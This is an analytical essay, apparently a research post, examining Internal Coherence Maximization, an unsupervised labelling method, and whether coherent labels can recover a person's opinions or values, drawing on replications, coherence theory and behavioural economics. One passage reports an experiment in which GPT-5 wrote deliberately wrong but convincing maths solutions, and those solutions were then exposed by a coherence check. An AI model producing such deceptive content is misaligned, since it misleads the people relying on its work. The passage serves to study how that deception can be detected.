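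The odds that the search settles on Ruth's answers are even lower than 1 in 70,000. The search changes labels one at a time, except when it fixes contradictions, and it always proposes the label to which the model gives the higher probability. If it started from the typical set, it would propose "no" again for each question and never try her answers. If it started from her answers, it would propose replacing whichever one it picked first, since each has a probability below a half. The contradiction penalty wouldn't help her much either, because the typical labels would need 56 contradictory pairs to lose their lead, and three questions form only three pairs.

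### Results on questions with known answers

Wen and colleagues tested ICM mainly on three benchmarks. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and the task is to say whether a proposed solution is correct. TruthfulQA contains true and false answers to questions that people often get wrong. Alpaca contains pairs of chatbot replies, and the task is to say which is more helpful and harmless. The researchers used ICM to label about 2,000 to 2,500 training items from each benchmark, trained the same base model on those labels, and tested it on new items. They compared the results with those from training on gold labels or, for Alpaca, human labels.

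| Benchmark | Base model before training | CCS | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on gold or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, ICM came within about a point of the gold labels, a gap not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. It also did better than labels from GPT-4o, a larger commercial model trained extensively on human feedback. Wen and colleagues at first thought the results were "too good to be true", so they repeated the experiments on several datasets and ran the search on a file with the gold labels deleted. One of them also replicated the findings with separate code and another model.

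The Alpaca result does not quite show that ICM labels more accurately than people do, because the test counted the majority verdict of four people as correct, while each human training label came from one person. A single rater's labels reflect personal taste as well as mistakes, and scoring against the majority counts both as errors. A method that favours predictable judgements should do well on such a test, even if it predicts individual raters' preferences poorly.

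A fourth task separates consistency from accuracy more clearly. The model was given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. The five people Wen and colleagues hired never contradicted themselves but were right only 60% of the time. ICM reached 79.7%, compared with 80.5% for gold labels. The model evidently had information about how men and women write that the raters lacked. Ruth's opinions are more like the taste for poems about the sun, because she has information about them that the model lacks.

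#### What the contradiction rules contribute

When Wen and colleagues removed the rules against contradiction, TruthfulQA results became only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave every item the same label. They concluded that mutual predictability matters most and that the rules mainly prevent this kind of collapse.

Such rules rarely apply to opinion surveys, so a set of labels that are all "agree" may break none of them. A researcher could add a version of each question with the opposite meaning and forbid the same answer to both. But someone would have to write these reversals, and the wording experiments show that people do not always treat the two versions as opposites.

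#### Equally accurate labels with errors in random places

Wen and colleagues tested whether any labels of similar accuracy would work as well as ICM's, as they would if the models simply tolerated errors in their examples. They made sets of labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had their errors in random places, then showed Llama models both kinds as examples. ICM's labels always led to substantially better answers on new items.

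Since both sets were equally accurate, the difference must come from which items are mislabeled. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task better. If each set has 10 wrong labels in 100, ICM's errors will mostly be on items that the model would have got wrong anyway, so they do little to change how it answers other questions. Ten random errors will include some very easy items, and a plainly wrong answer to an easy question makes it harder for the model to work out what the task is.

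So the experiment is good evidence that coherent labels make better examples for the model that produced them, but it gives no reason to think their errors are closer to the truth. If the same thing happened with opinions, ICM's errors about Ruth would fall mainly on the answers that the model rates as unlikely for her. A model that learned from those labels would then give consistent answers for Ruth and repeat the same mistakes.

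#### Larger models and human labels

The basic algorithm needs all the labelled items to fit into the model's prompt, which is impractical for long conversations. For larger jobs, Wen and colleagues describe a variant that divides the items into groups. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the other groups, uses that copy to relabel the group, and resolves contradictions in favour of the most confident prediction. It then repeats the whole process. The variant has no temperature and no step for rejecting a label, so its success would not show that the annealing search is necessary.

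In a revised version of the paper, Wen and colleagues trained reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during RLHF, and found that human labels sometimes work better. With 5,000 pairs of replies, ICM did slightly better than high-quality human labels for Claude 3.5 Haiku but worse on average for the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. When there were only 512 human labels, ICM could do better, mainly because it could use 5,000 unlabelled pairs. When they used the reward models to train chatbots, the chatbot trained without human labels matched the one trained with them on average, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

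### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

ICM combines several techniques that could each improve a model's answers, and its good results do not show which of them matter. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested some of them separately on the same datasets. They measured how much each method narrowed the gap between a base model given no examples and one given many gold examples.

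Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93% of the gap. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with gold examples. The examples show the model what kind of question to expect and what form the answer should take, even though random labels contain no information about the right answers. Much of ICM's improvement over the untrained model may therefore come from presenting the task clearly.

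On GSM8K, random labels reached about 61%, compared with about 68% for gold examples. To close this gap, Shrivastava and colleagues used bootstrapping, in which the model's answers from one round become the examples for the next. Bootstrapping combined with rules against contradiction closed 83 to 100% of the gap. Training the model on such labels, instead of showing them as examples, closed 91 to 99% of the equivalent gap. Starting with the most confident predictions helped on TruthfulQA in the first round but made little difference after that.

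These results weaken the case for ICM's particular score and search, but not necessarily for coherence. Shrivastava and colleagues note that bootstrapping chooses each new label to fit earlier ones, so it often raises mutual predictability without measuring it. They also found that the rules against contradiction were one of the two most useful components. On Alpaca and GSM8K, training on the model's unaided answers, after making them consistent, did almost as well as training on gold labels. This is less encouraging for opinion surveys than for maths.

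The near-match with gold labels also depends on having little data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets from about 2,000 items to about 30,000, accuracy with gold labels rose by around 10 percentage points. The simple methods mostly did not improve, and some fell to 50–55%. The researchers did not test ICM at this size. They suggest that larger training runs teach a model something new as well as drawing out what it already knows. Ruth's idiosyncratic opinions would also be new to the model, and it could not learn them from more unlabelled questions.

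The standard benchmarks may also be unusually easy for this kind of method. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested bootstrapping and several other methods, though not ICM itself, on harder datasets. One contained public statements that varied in accuracy and in whether they leaned left or right. Most methods sorted them by political leaning even when prompted to judge accuracy. Another dataset mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to happen. A good method would be confident about the maths and give the political claims intermediate scores, but none did so reliably.

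### Problems with reproducing ICM

#### A consistency rule that may leak answers

TruthfulQA lists several possible answers to each question, and a method has to label each one true or false. In a summary of the work, Wen and colleagues give their rule as "two different answers to a question cannot both be correct". But according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule in the experiments used the gold labels, requiring ICM to give two answers the same label if their gold labels matched and different labels if they didn't.

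The search uses information about which answers share the same gold label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and the listed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four have the same gold label, so the search must mark them all true or all false. They cannot all be the biggest, and London and Rome are capitals, so all four must be false. A model with no information about Saint Petersburg can therefore still label that answer correctly.

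The leak probably doesn't explain most of the TruthfulQA result, because Wen and colleagues found only a moderate drop when they removed the consistency rules altogether. But the leak makes the 90.9% hard to compare with scores from methods that did not use this rule.

#### Accuracy that collapsed during the search

Shrivastava and colleagues also ran the published ICM code on two of the datasets, using settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, before the search had labelled all 256 items. On the blog posts, it reached about 65% and then gradually fell to 60%. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems.

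Stopping early would have given better labels, but a person using ICM would not know when to stop, because the method is meant for cases without gold labels and they would see only the score. Shrivastava and colleagues report how accuracy changed during the search but not how the score changed, so there are two possible explanations. If the score fell along with the accuracy, the search was failing to find coherent labels, and restarting it might help. If the score kept rising, the most coherent labels were not the correct ones, and a better search would make the labels less accurate.

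ICM does not always fail in this way. Alizadeh and colleagues used it to get accurate labels for moral judgements, and Mahbub and colleagues used it to get useful labels for opinions. Mahbub and colleagues ran the search from several random starts and kept the highest-scoring labels. This is a sensible precaution if the failed runs also have low scores, but it cannot help if an inaccurate set of labels scores highest.

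A smaller problem was that the prompts in the published code ended with a space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number rather than "True" or "False". Removing the space improved accuracy a little when the prompt contained no examples and more when it contained randomly labelled ones. Shrivastava and colleagues could not rerun ICM successfully, so they compared their methods with the original ICM figures, which may be somewhat unfair to ICM. But the space may also have lowered the accuracy of the untrained models in the original study, making ICM's improvement look larger.

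#### Why the cost grows so quickly

Each time ICM considers a label, it recalculates the probability of every label already in the set. On average, about half the items have labels, so labelling n items takes at least n × n/2 predictions, and doubling the number of items quadruples the work. For 256 items, that is about 33,000 predictions. The real number is higher because Wen and colleagues needed two to four attempts per item on average.

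Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 items with ICM, using the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on four H200 chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Alizadeh and colleagues used a random sample of 2,024 judgements from a collection of about 1.7 million because ICM takes so much compute. Labelling even that sample would take at least two million predictions.

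Labeling a survey takes fewer predictions if each person or group has a separate search. A search over 100 questions needs at least 5,000 predictions, so separate searches for 1,000 people would need at least five million. A single search over all 100,000 answers would need at least five billion, and the answers would not fit into a prompt. However, each separate search cannot use information from the others.

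## Asking what the most coherent answers are evidence of

Suppose the search works as intended and returns the most coherent labels for Ruth's seven questions. We can learn something about her from those labels only if there is a reason to expect answers that fit together to be right. There is such a reason for questions of fact, and it is easiest to see with witnesses.

### When agreement is evidence

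Two people separately tell us whether a shop was open last night. Beforehand we think it equally likely that it was open or closed, and each of them is right with probability r, whatever the other one says. They are both right with probability r² and both wrong with probability (1 − r)². If they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore

r² / (r² + (1 − r)²).

If two independent witnesses each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability r = .7, then when they agree, the probability that they are right is .49 / (.49 + .09) = .84, so they are a better guide together than either is alone. With r = .5, the probability stays at .5, because agreement between people who answer at random is not evidence that they are right.

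Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more ways to be wrong. C. I. Lewis compared such agreement to drawing the one white marble from a very large number several times in a row. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If two witnesses name the same person, they are right with probability .16 / (.16 + .36/9) = .80. The effect is weakest for questions with only two possible answers.

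The calculation assumes that the witnesses are independent. Without that assumption, liars could make their story credible simply by agreeing on it in advance, an idea that Lewis dismissed as absurd. Olsson (2002) points out in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that a little influence between witnesses weakens the support only a little. If the second witness copies the first witness half the time, the .84 in the example falls to .75. If the second always copies, it falls to .70, the same as with a single witness.

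The witnesses also need some credibility of their own. The philosopher Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that enough independent agreement would make reports believable even if each was worthless by itself. Olsson proved that this is impossible under the usual definitions. A worthless report is just as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, so the ratio of those two probabilities is one. Combining independent reports multiplies their ratios, so any number of worthless reports leaves the probability of the claim unchanged.

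Michael Huemer published a simpler version of the proof in 1997 but later changed his mind. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), he instead defines a report as having no credibility of its own if it provides no evidence when the other witness fails to confirm it. Under this definition, agreement between such reports can be evidence. But when yes and no are equally likely beforehand, two witnesses who are each right 70% of the time also meet the definition, because a yes from one and a no from the other cancel out. The definition therefore saves BonJour's claim partly by including witnesses whom most of us would call fairly credible.

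ICM's labels all come from one model, and the search chooses each label based on the others, so they are not independent reports. Any independence has to come from the training text. Many people have written about rainfall in Boston, often independently, and the same weather influenced what they all wrote, which is a good reason to trust a coherent set of labels about rainfall. People who write about immigration mostly report their own opinions, and nothing about Ruth influenced what they wrote. Their agreement is good evidence of what people commonly think, but it is evidence about Ruth only to the extent that she resembles them.

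Ruth's own repeated answers are closer to independent reports on the same thing. If everyone has an opinion and misreports it 18% of the time, two matching answers have a 95% chance of being right, from .82² / (.82² + .18²). This assumes that she has an opinion to report and didn't just repeat her first answer from memory.

### Why a more coherent set can be less likely to be true

Labels on different questions can support one another without meaning the same thing, like the three statements about the robbery. But *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) proves that no measure of such coherence based on probabilities can guarantee that, other things being equal, the more coherent of two sets is more likely to be true.

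They imagine several independent sources, each reporting one claim. Let x be the probability that a source reports its claim if it is false, divided by the probability that it does so if it is true. A perfect source has x = 0 and a worthless one has x = 1. Let aᵢ be the probability, before any reports, that exactly i of the n claims are false. Once all the reports are in, the probability that every claim is true is

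a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ).

The formula for two witnesses is a special case. When both report the same claim, and that claim has even prior odds, their reports are either both true or both false. So a₀ and a₂ are each 1/2, a₁ is 0, and x is (1 − r)/r.

Bovens and Hartmann then compare two sets of three claims. Each set has a 5% chance of being entirely true before the reports arrive.

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, if x = .1 | All true, if x = .5 |
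|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | .05 | .30 | .10 | .55 | .61 | .17 |
| Set 2 | .05 | .20 | .70 | .05 | .65 | .15 |

Set 2 is more likely to be true if the sources are good, and set 1 is more likely if they are poor. A measure of coherence that depends only on how probable the claims are, separately and together, must rank the sets the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

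Olsson later proved a similar result with just two witnesses who make the same claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. He varied how probable the claim was beforehand and showed that, for any nontrivial measure of coherence, some level of trust in the witnesses makes the less coherent case more probable.

These results mean that greater coherence doesn't guarantee greater probability, but it may still be a useful rule of thumb. The differences in the table are small. The encyclopedia also reports computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost every established measure, the more coherent set was usually the more probable one. Huemer adds that other things are equal only if each claim in one set is as probable beforehand as its counterpart in the other, and the proof fails if we require this. Even as a rule of thumb, coherence is useful only if each source has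 some credibility on its own.

Mutual predictability, the measure that ICM uses, can also be high for statements that are rarely true together. Olsson imagines a town where all students like parties and nobody else does, all people in their eighties watch birds and nobody else does, and hardly anyone in their eighties is a student. Four statements describe a murder suspect: the suspect is a student, likes parties, is in their eighties and watches birds. Olsson uses this example against Lewis's definition of coherence, because each statement is more probable given the other three, even though a student who likes parties is hardly ever a birdwatcher in their eighties.

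The example is also a problem for ICM's score. Each of the four labels follows with certainty from the others, so the set gets the highest possible score of 0. Labels describing an ordinary student, an ordinary person in their eighties, or somebody who is neither would also score 0, so we can't use the score to tell which of the four descriptions fits the suspect.

### Coherence as closeness to the pretrained model

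Qiu and colleagues avoid these ties by defining coherence as the log probability of the whole set of answers. In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% put mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the more coherent pair, even though more people choose ketchup than mayonnaise for fries. So the most coherent set may not consist of the most popular answer to each question.

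The probability of a set also determines how briefly we can describe it. An efficient code gives likely sets shorter descriptions, and a set with probability P takes about −log₂ P bits. Mayonnaise on both takes 1.7 bits, while mustard and ketchup take 2.5. The most coherent set is therefore the one with the shortest description in a code based on the pretrained model's probabilities (the base model's, in ICM's case).

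Machine learning has long used short descriptions for regularization. A model trained on few examples can easily fit their accidental features, and penalising complicated answers reduces this risk. Qiu and colleagues describe a search for coherence as a regularizer that pulls answers towards what is likely under the pretrained model, and they treat ICM as a close relative of such a search.

#### What the guarantee covers

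Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for searches that also have some correct labels to work with. Suppose that we know N correct labels, chosen at random, and pick the set that best balances matching them against being coherent. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of all labels that are correct is at least

1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N),

where G is twice the number of bits needed to describe the correct labels, plus about 1.44. The guarantee is stronger when the correct labels are less surprising, so the best model to use is one that expects them. Qiu and colleagues conclude that this is normally the pretrained model, because it is the best available approximation to whatever process produced the data. They are careful about how much this proves. A method with the best worst-case guarantee can still do worse than others in typical cases, and they have not compared it with other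 regularizers.

The theorem takes the correct labels as given. If "correct" means what people usually write, a pretrained model should assign the correct labels high probability. If it means what Ruth thinks, the formula depends on how many bits the model needs to describe her answers. Suppose she has views on 100 questions and the model needs 60 bits to describe them, compared with 100 bits for coin tosses. The formula then requires about 1,000 correct labels, ten times the number of questions, to guarantee with 95% confidence that the model gets even half her answers right. ICM starts with none of her answers, so the formula doesn't guarantee that it will get any of them right.

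This means the theorem gives no reason to expect the method to succeed for Ruth, though it may still succeed, since worst-case bounds are often very loose. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that searches without any labels can still work because the training text already serves as the labels. This is plausible for school maths, which appears throughout the training text, unlike Ruth's opinions.

#### Falsehoods that fit together

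An experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows why coherence can expose errors of fact. They had GPT-5 write both honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones for groups of about five related maths problems. A very small language model, rating the solutions one at a time, assigned higher probability to the deceptive ones. But the honest solutions made one another more predictable than the deceptive ones did, and this difference revealed the deception. Qiu and colleagues think the difference arises because a deceptive solution has to avoid true statements that would expose it, and those statements appear in the solutions to related problems.

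A mistake about Ruth doesn't have to clash with anything in this way. If a label gets her view on immigration wrong, her other answers may not reveal the mistake, because people's firm opinions on immigration are barely connected to the rest of what they think.

Qiu and colleagues also consider the objection that a search might settle on a coherent set of falsehoods, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that most falsehoods conflict with what the model learned in training, though they leave open whether this is enough to pick out a single best set. They add that wrong ideologies are usually incoherent, citing the conflict between the defence of slavery and universal human rights. But people can remove that conflict by giving up either side, and some defenders of slavery rejected universal rights, so coherence could expose the conflict without showing which side was wrong.

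For values, Qiu and colleagues suggest replacing the pretrained model with one already trained to behave well. That could work, but the values would come from whoever trained the replacement. They also warn that a slight mismatch between that model and what people want could do unlimited harm, because the search keeps pushing in the direction of the mismatch.

Even in maths, there were signs that the search pushed too hard for coherence. In one test, a small Llama model's accuracy on school problems rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds of search, but accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%. That figure exaggerates the peak because the best rounds were chosen afterwards. Still, Qiu and colleagues had already had to mix in the model's original predictions because the search sometimes collapsed in early runs, perhaps onto coherent but poor answers.

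### What could make a label about values correct

It is less obvious what makes a label correct for values than for maths problems. The simplest candidate is a match with a latent attitude. If Ruth has a stable opinion about health spending, the correct label is the one that matches it, and if she has no opinion, neither label is correct. When she has one, coherence can be evidence of the correct label, as it is for maths problems. That evidence is stronger the more closely her opinions follow the packages of opinions that other people have learned.

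Coherence is only one source of evidence about a person's latent attitudes, and usually a weaker one than asking them. Mahbub and colleagues need it to be more than evidence, because they hold that coherence is part of what makes a value label right. They appeal to reflective equilibrium to support this.

#### Reflective equilibrium and Brandt's objection

Nelson Goodman described the method in 1955, before Rawls named it, as a way of justifying rules of inference. We give up a rule if it leads to conclusions we refuse to accept, and we give up a conclusion if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. The resulting agreement between rules and conclusions justifies both. Rawls applied the method to justice. In 1979, Norman Daniels argued for a "wide" version, in which principles and judgements must also fit background theories, such as theories of what a person is and what morality does in a society.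 He wanted these theories to rest partly on separate judgements, so that checking the fit would not just count the same judgements twice.

Richard Brandt objected in the same year that coherence doesn't help if the judgements we start from have no credibility. Someone brought up with prejudices could make them perfectly coherent, and they would still be prejudices. Olsson proved the same point for witnesses, whose agreement is no evidence if their individual reports have no credibility.

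Rawls defends the method by admitting only considered judgements, which removes some known causes of error, such as anger and self-interest, but not a bad upbringing. Daniels answers that we trust our eyes because science eventually explained why they are reliable, and that it is too early to demand a similar explanation for moral judgements. That may be right, but it means relying on moral judgements before we have the explanation.

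A bolder reply is that a moral judgement is right because it survives reflection, not because it matches a fact that exists apart from reflection. On this view, we need not ask whether the judgement was reliable to begin with. This would make coherence part of correctness, as Mahbub and colleagues want. But there may then be no single right answer, because two people who start from different judgements may reach different equilibria, and so may one person who considers the arguments in a different order.

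The bolder reply also gives little support to a search that doesn't involve the person. An equilibrium has authority over Ruth because it starts from her judgements and she accepts each revision. ICM doesn't start from her judgements or principles, and she accepts none of its revisions. At best, its labels predict where her reflection would end. Even a coherent prediction can be wrong, and testing this one would mean presenting the conflicts to her and seeing what she did.

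#### The inner rational agent

Economists have had a similar argument about inconsistent choices. Many measure how well off people are by whether they get what they prefer, which is difficult if those preferences change with the wording or setting of a choice. A common solution, called "preference purification", is to treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and reconstruct what the person would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly.

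Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this assumes a strange picture of human beings, in which each of us contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts what it does. If there is no such agent, removing the distortions may not uncover any preferences. A search for the coherent opinions behind Ruth's answers could rest on the same assumption about her.

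Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification without assuming an inner agent. He relies on structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together. We can then understand purified preferences as meeting a standard, without supposing that they already exist in the person's head.

This is a good answer to the charge of bad psychology, but it leaves another problem. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, grants that people ought to have consistent preferences, but it doesn't follow that they ought to have one particular consistent set. If several sets meet the standard and fit the person's desires equally well, an economist who picks one has not discovered what the person wants.

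### Three equally good ways to repair a cycle

One of Thoma's examples, with the names of the flats changed, shows how this happens. Someone is choosing between three flats at the same rent.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Medium | Short | Far |
| B | Small | Medium | Close |
| C | Large | Long | Medium |

The person prefers whichever flat is better on more of the three features. A beats B on size and commute, B beats C on commute and nature, and C beats A on size and nature. So they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No ranking of the flats can match all three preferences.

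Reversing any one of the choices solves the problem.

| Choice reversed | Resulting ranking | Best flat |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | A |
| A over B | B, C, A | B |
| B over C | C, A, B | C |

Each of these rankings keeps two of the three choices, and the other three possible rankings keep only one. Changing as few choices as possible therefore gives three equally good results, each with a different flat ranked first. All three are consistent, so consistency can't break the tie either.

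A good reason to want a ranking is that, without one, an estate agent could move this person from B to A, from A to C, from C back to B, and so on for ever, charging a small fee each time. Any of the three rankings would prevent this.

Repeating the questions might break the tie if the person sticks to two of the choices and wavers on the third. Asking how strong each preference is might also help. If someone would pay an extra €50 a month to have A instead of B, or B instead of C, but only €5 to have C instead of A, they could reasonably reverse the last choice. But the person may never have settled how much a shorter commute is worth compared with a bigger flat. Thoma argues that, in that case, it is indeterminate which flat would be best for them until they decide.

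Ties can also arise when the options involve risk. In a problem devised by Maurice Allais and updated by Thoma, people first choose between a certain €250 million and a lottery with a 10% chance of €1.25 billion, an 89% chance of €250 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of €250 million and a 10% chance of €1.25 billion. Many people take the certain €250 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of €1.25 billion in the second. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, rules out this combination. They can satisfy the theory by becoming less cautious in the first choice or more cautious in the second. Thoma suspects that often nothing in their minds determines which change would be truer to them.

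A search based on a language model would pick the flat that best fitted the model's predictions instead of reporting a tie. It might pick the one with the short commute, because people often complain about commuting. Thoma describes a similar tendency among policymakers to assume that shoppers torn between healthy and unhealthy food really want the healthy food. The choice may be a good one, but it comes from the policymakers' values rather than the shoppers'.

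An alternative is to leave some options unranked. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a framework in which the economist first sets aside choices that rest on a clear mistake, such as a false belief, and then counts one option as better than another only if the person consistently chooses it. The framework would still rank options for a person who always chose the same way. ICM cannot leave items undecided, because it must label every item.

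### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

Asking people how much they would pay for something assumes that their prices reflect how much they value it. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) found that people's prices can be consistent with one another and still depend on an irrelevant number.

In one of the six experiments, 55 students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might really have to buy one of the products. Students whose numbers were above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the lowest numbers offered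 $16 on average, and the fifth with the highest offered $56.

The students' prices nevertheless made sense relative to one another. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a trackball and a highly rated wine more than a lesser one. Someone who saw only one student's list would find nothing wrong with it.

In another experiment, people listened to an unpleasant noise and said how much money they would want to hear it again. Those who were first asked whether they would do so for 50 cents wanted roughly 60 cents on average, while those first asked about 10 cents wanted roughly 40. The effect of the first question did not fade as people gained experience of the noise. Yet both groups wanted more money for longer noises. Ariely and colleagues concluded that such patterns create an illusion of order, as if stable preferences had produced them.

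The size of the effect is in some doubt. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a considerably weaker effect. But even a weak effect would show the same limitation, because a consistency test can't detect an error that shifts all of a person's answers together.

The starting point can even decide whether people see something as good or bad. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec describe three studies of this in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*. In one, they asked some students whether they would pay to hear a poetry reading, and others whether they would attend if paid. The first group then offered more money for a longer reading, while the second demanded more. Answers were consistent within each group but implied opposite opinions of the poetry between the two groups.

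Political questions may be less open to this than noises and poetry readings, since people have often heard the arguments before. But if Ruth based her first answer about the trade treaty on the sound of its name, then answered related questions to match, her answers would look more coherent than those of someone who had considered each question separately, and a search for inconsistencies would find nothing to correct.

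### Behaviour that fits any set of values

Even knowing everything a person would say and do in every situation would not be enough to separate what they want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They divide an explanation of behaviour into two parts: a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which describes how the person turns those wants into actions, including all their biases and errors. Only the combination has to match the behaviour, so any reward function can fit if we pair it with a suitable planner.

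Suppose Ruth always takes tea when offered tea or coffee. She may prefer tea and choose what she prefers. She may prefer coffee and always choose what she likes less. Or she may not care, and take tea out of habit. All three explanations predict tea every time, so watching her for longer won't show which is right.

Choosing the simplest explanation might rule out the second one in the tea example, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that for a real person with biases, simplicity favours the wrong explanations. Any explanation has to reproduce all of the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. An explanation that treats everything the person does as exactly what they want adds almost nothing to the description, and neither does one in which they want nothing at all. A reasonable explanation is longer because it has to identify which actions are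 mistakes and why.

Simplicity also cannot rule out the exact opposite of the reasonable explanation. Reversing both everything a person wants and how they act on it leaves the behaviour the same and makes the explanation hardly any longer. Two of the consistent sets in Wen and colleagues' example were opposites of this kind, one favouring honesty and the other lying. Choosing wrongly could be disastrous, because whatever an AI system does, the loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

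The argument about simplicity is not a complete proof, because the length of an explanation depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a programming language in which the reasonable explanation was the shortest. They argue only that this would not be true in a reasonable general-purpose language.

They conclude that we need normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that observation alone cannot supply. For example, we might assume that a price someone copied from their social security number is a mistake. People often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, so they seem to share many such assumptions.

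This is probably the best argument for letting a base model judge coherence. Its training text is full of people explaining one another's behaviour, so it has probably learned many of these shared assumptions, which a general preference for simplicity could not supply. It would predict that someone who asks for tea wants tea, and that someone who supports health spending wants better health care.

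The assumptions are least useful where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Ruth opposes spending more on "welfare" and supports spending more on "assistance to the poor". Some people would say that the harshness of "welfare" misled her, and others that the kindness of "assistance to the poor" did. A model that learned mostly from the first group would change her answer about welfare, while one that learned mostly from the second would change her answer about assistance to the poor.

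## Reading the tests on survey opinions and moral judgements

Mahbub and colleagues ran the main test of ICM on opinions, and Alizadeh and colleagues ran the main one on moral judgements. In both areas, ICM's labels worked about as well as labels from people. Whether ICM recovered anyone's values depends on the questions and on which answers counted as correct.

### The test on survey opinions

Mahbub and colleagues tested whether ICM's labels could help a chatbot represent a particular group's views. They gave a base model a persona, such as "people from Brazil", and used ICM to label a set of questions for that persona. They then showed the labelled questions to the chatbot version of the same model and asked it new questions about the same persona. For comparison, they ran the chatbot with no examples and with gold labels on the same questions.

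The table shows the results for their main model, Llama 3.1 70B.

| Dataset | Personas | Task | With ICM's labels | With gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 13 countries | Predict the country's most common survey answer | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | Democrats, Republicans, Independents | Predict the group's most common survey answer | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | Four styles of user, such as "direct, concise, fact-first" | Pick the reply the user prefers | 78.7% | 79.2% |
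| OvertonBench | Democrats, Republicans, Independents | Write an answer that represents the group | 4.29 out of 5 | 4.44 out of 5 |

With no examples, the chatbot scored 63.9% on GlobalOpinionQA and 69.5% on OpinionQA, so both kinds of label helped a good deal. The differences in accuracy between ICM and gold labels are too small to mean much. When Mahbub and colleagues divided GlobalOpinionQA into four parts and tested on each in turn, accuracy with ICM's labels ranged from 65.8% to 79.1%.

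On OvertonBench, a language model rated how well each answer represented the group. Without examples, the chatbot scored 4.75 for Democrats but only 2.80 for Republicans. ICM's examples raised the Republican score to 3.88 and barely changed the Democratic one. The base model evidently had information about Republicans that the chatbot wasn't using, and ICM recovered some of it without human labels.

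Mahbub and colleagues repeated the experiments with two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 3. ICM's labels beat gold labels in 8 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. But on GlobalOpinionQA, only the largest Llama model matched gold labels, and most of the others achieved between half and two thirds of the improvement that gold labels gave. On three of the four datasets, the smallest model, OLMo 3 7B, did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples.

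The accuracy of the labels varied by group. They matched the most common answer 89% of the time for Democrats, 90% for Republicans and 76% for Independents, whose opinions don't follow any party's set of positions. Among countries, accuracy ranged from 72% for Pakistan to 89% for Germany. The labels improved the chatbot's answers significantly for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents, Nigeria or Russia, and made them worse for Brazil.

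### Coherent labels against equally accurate ones

About a fifth of ICM's labels for the 13 countries were wrong, yet they helped the chatbot as much as gold labels did. Mahbub and colleagues think this is because ICM's labels are coherent as a set. To test this, they randomly made some right labels wrong and some wrong labels right, keeping the set as accurate as before but making it less coherent. The chatbot did worse with these labels in 23 of the 24 combinations.

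Coherent labels also made the chatbot more consistent. When Mahbub and colleagues asked it separately about the two possible answers to a question, it was more likely to accept exactly one if its examples had ICM labels rather than gold labels. They conclude from these results that coherence is "a key design principle for scalable value specification". If they are right, anyone describing a group's values to an AI system should worry less about whether each example is correct and more about whether the examples form a recognisable whole.

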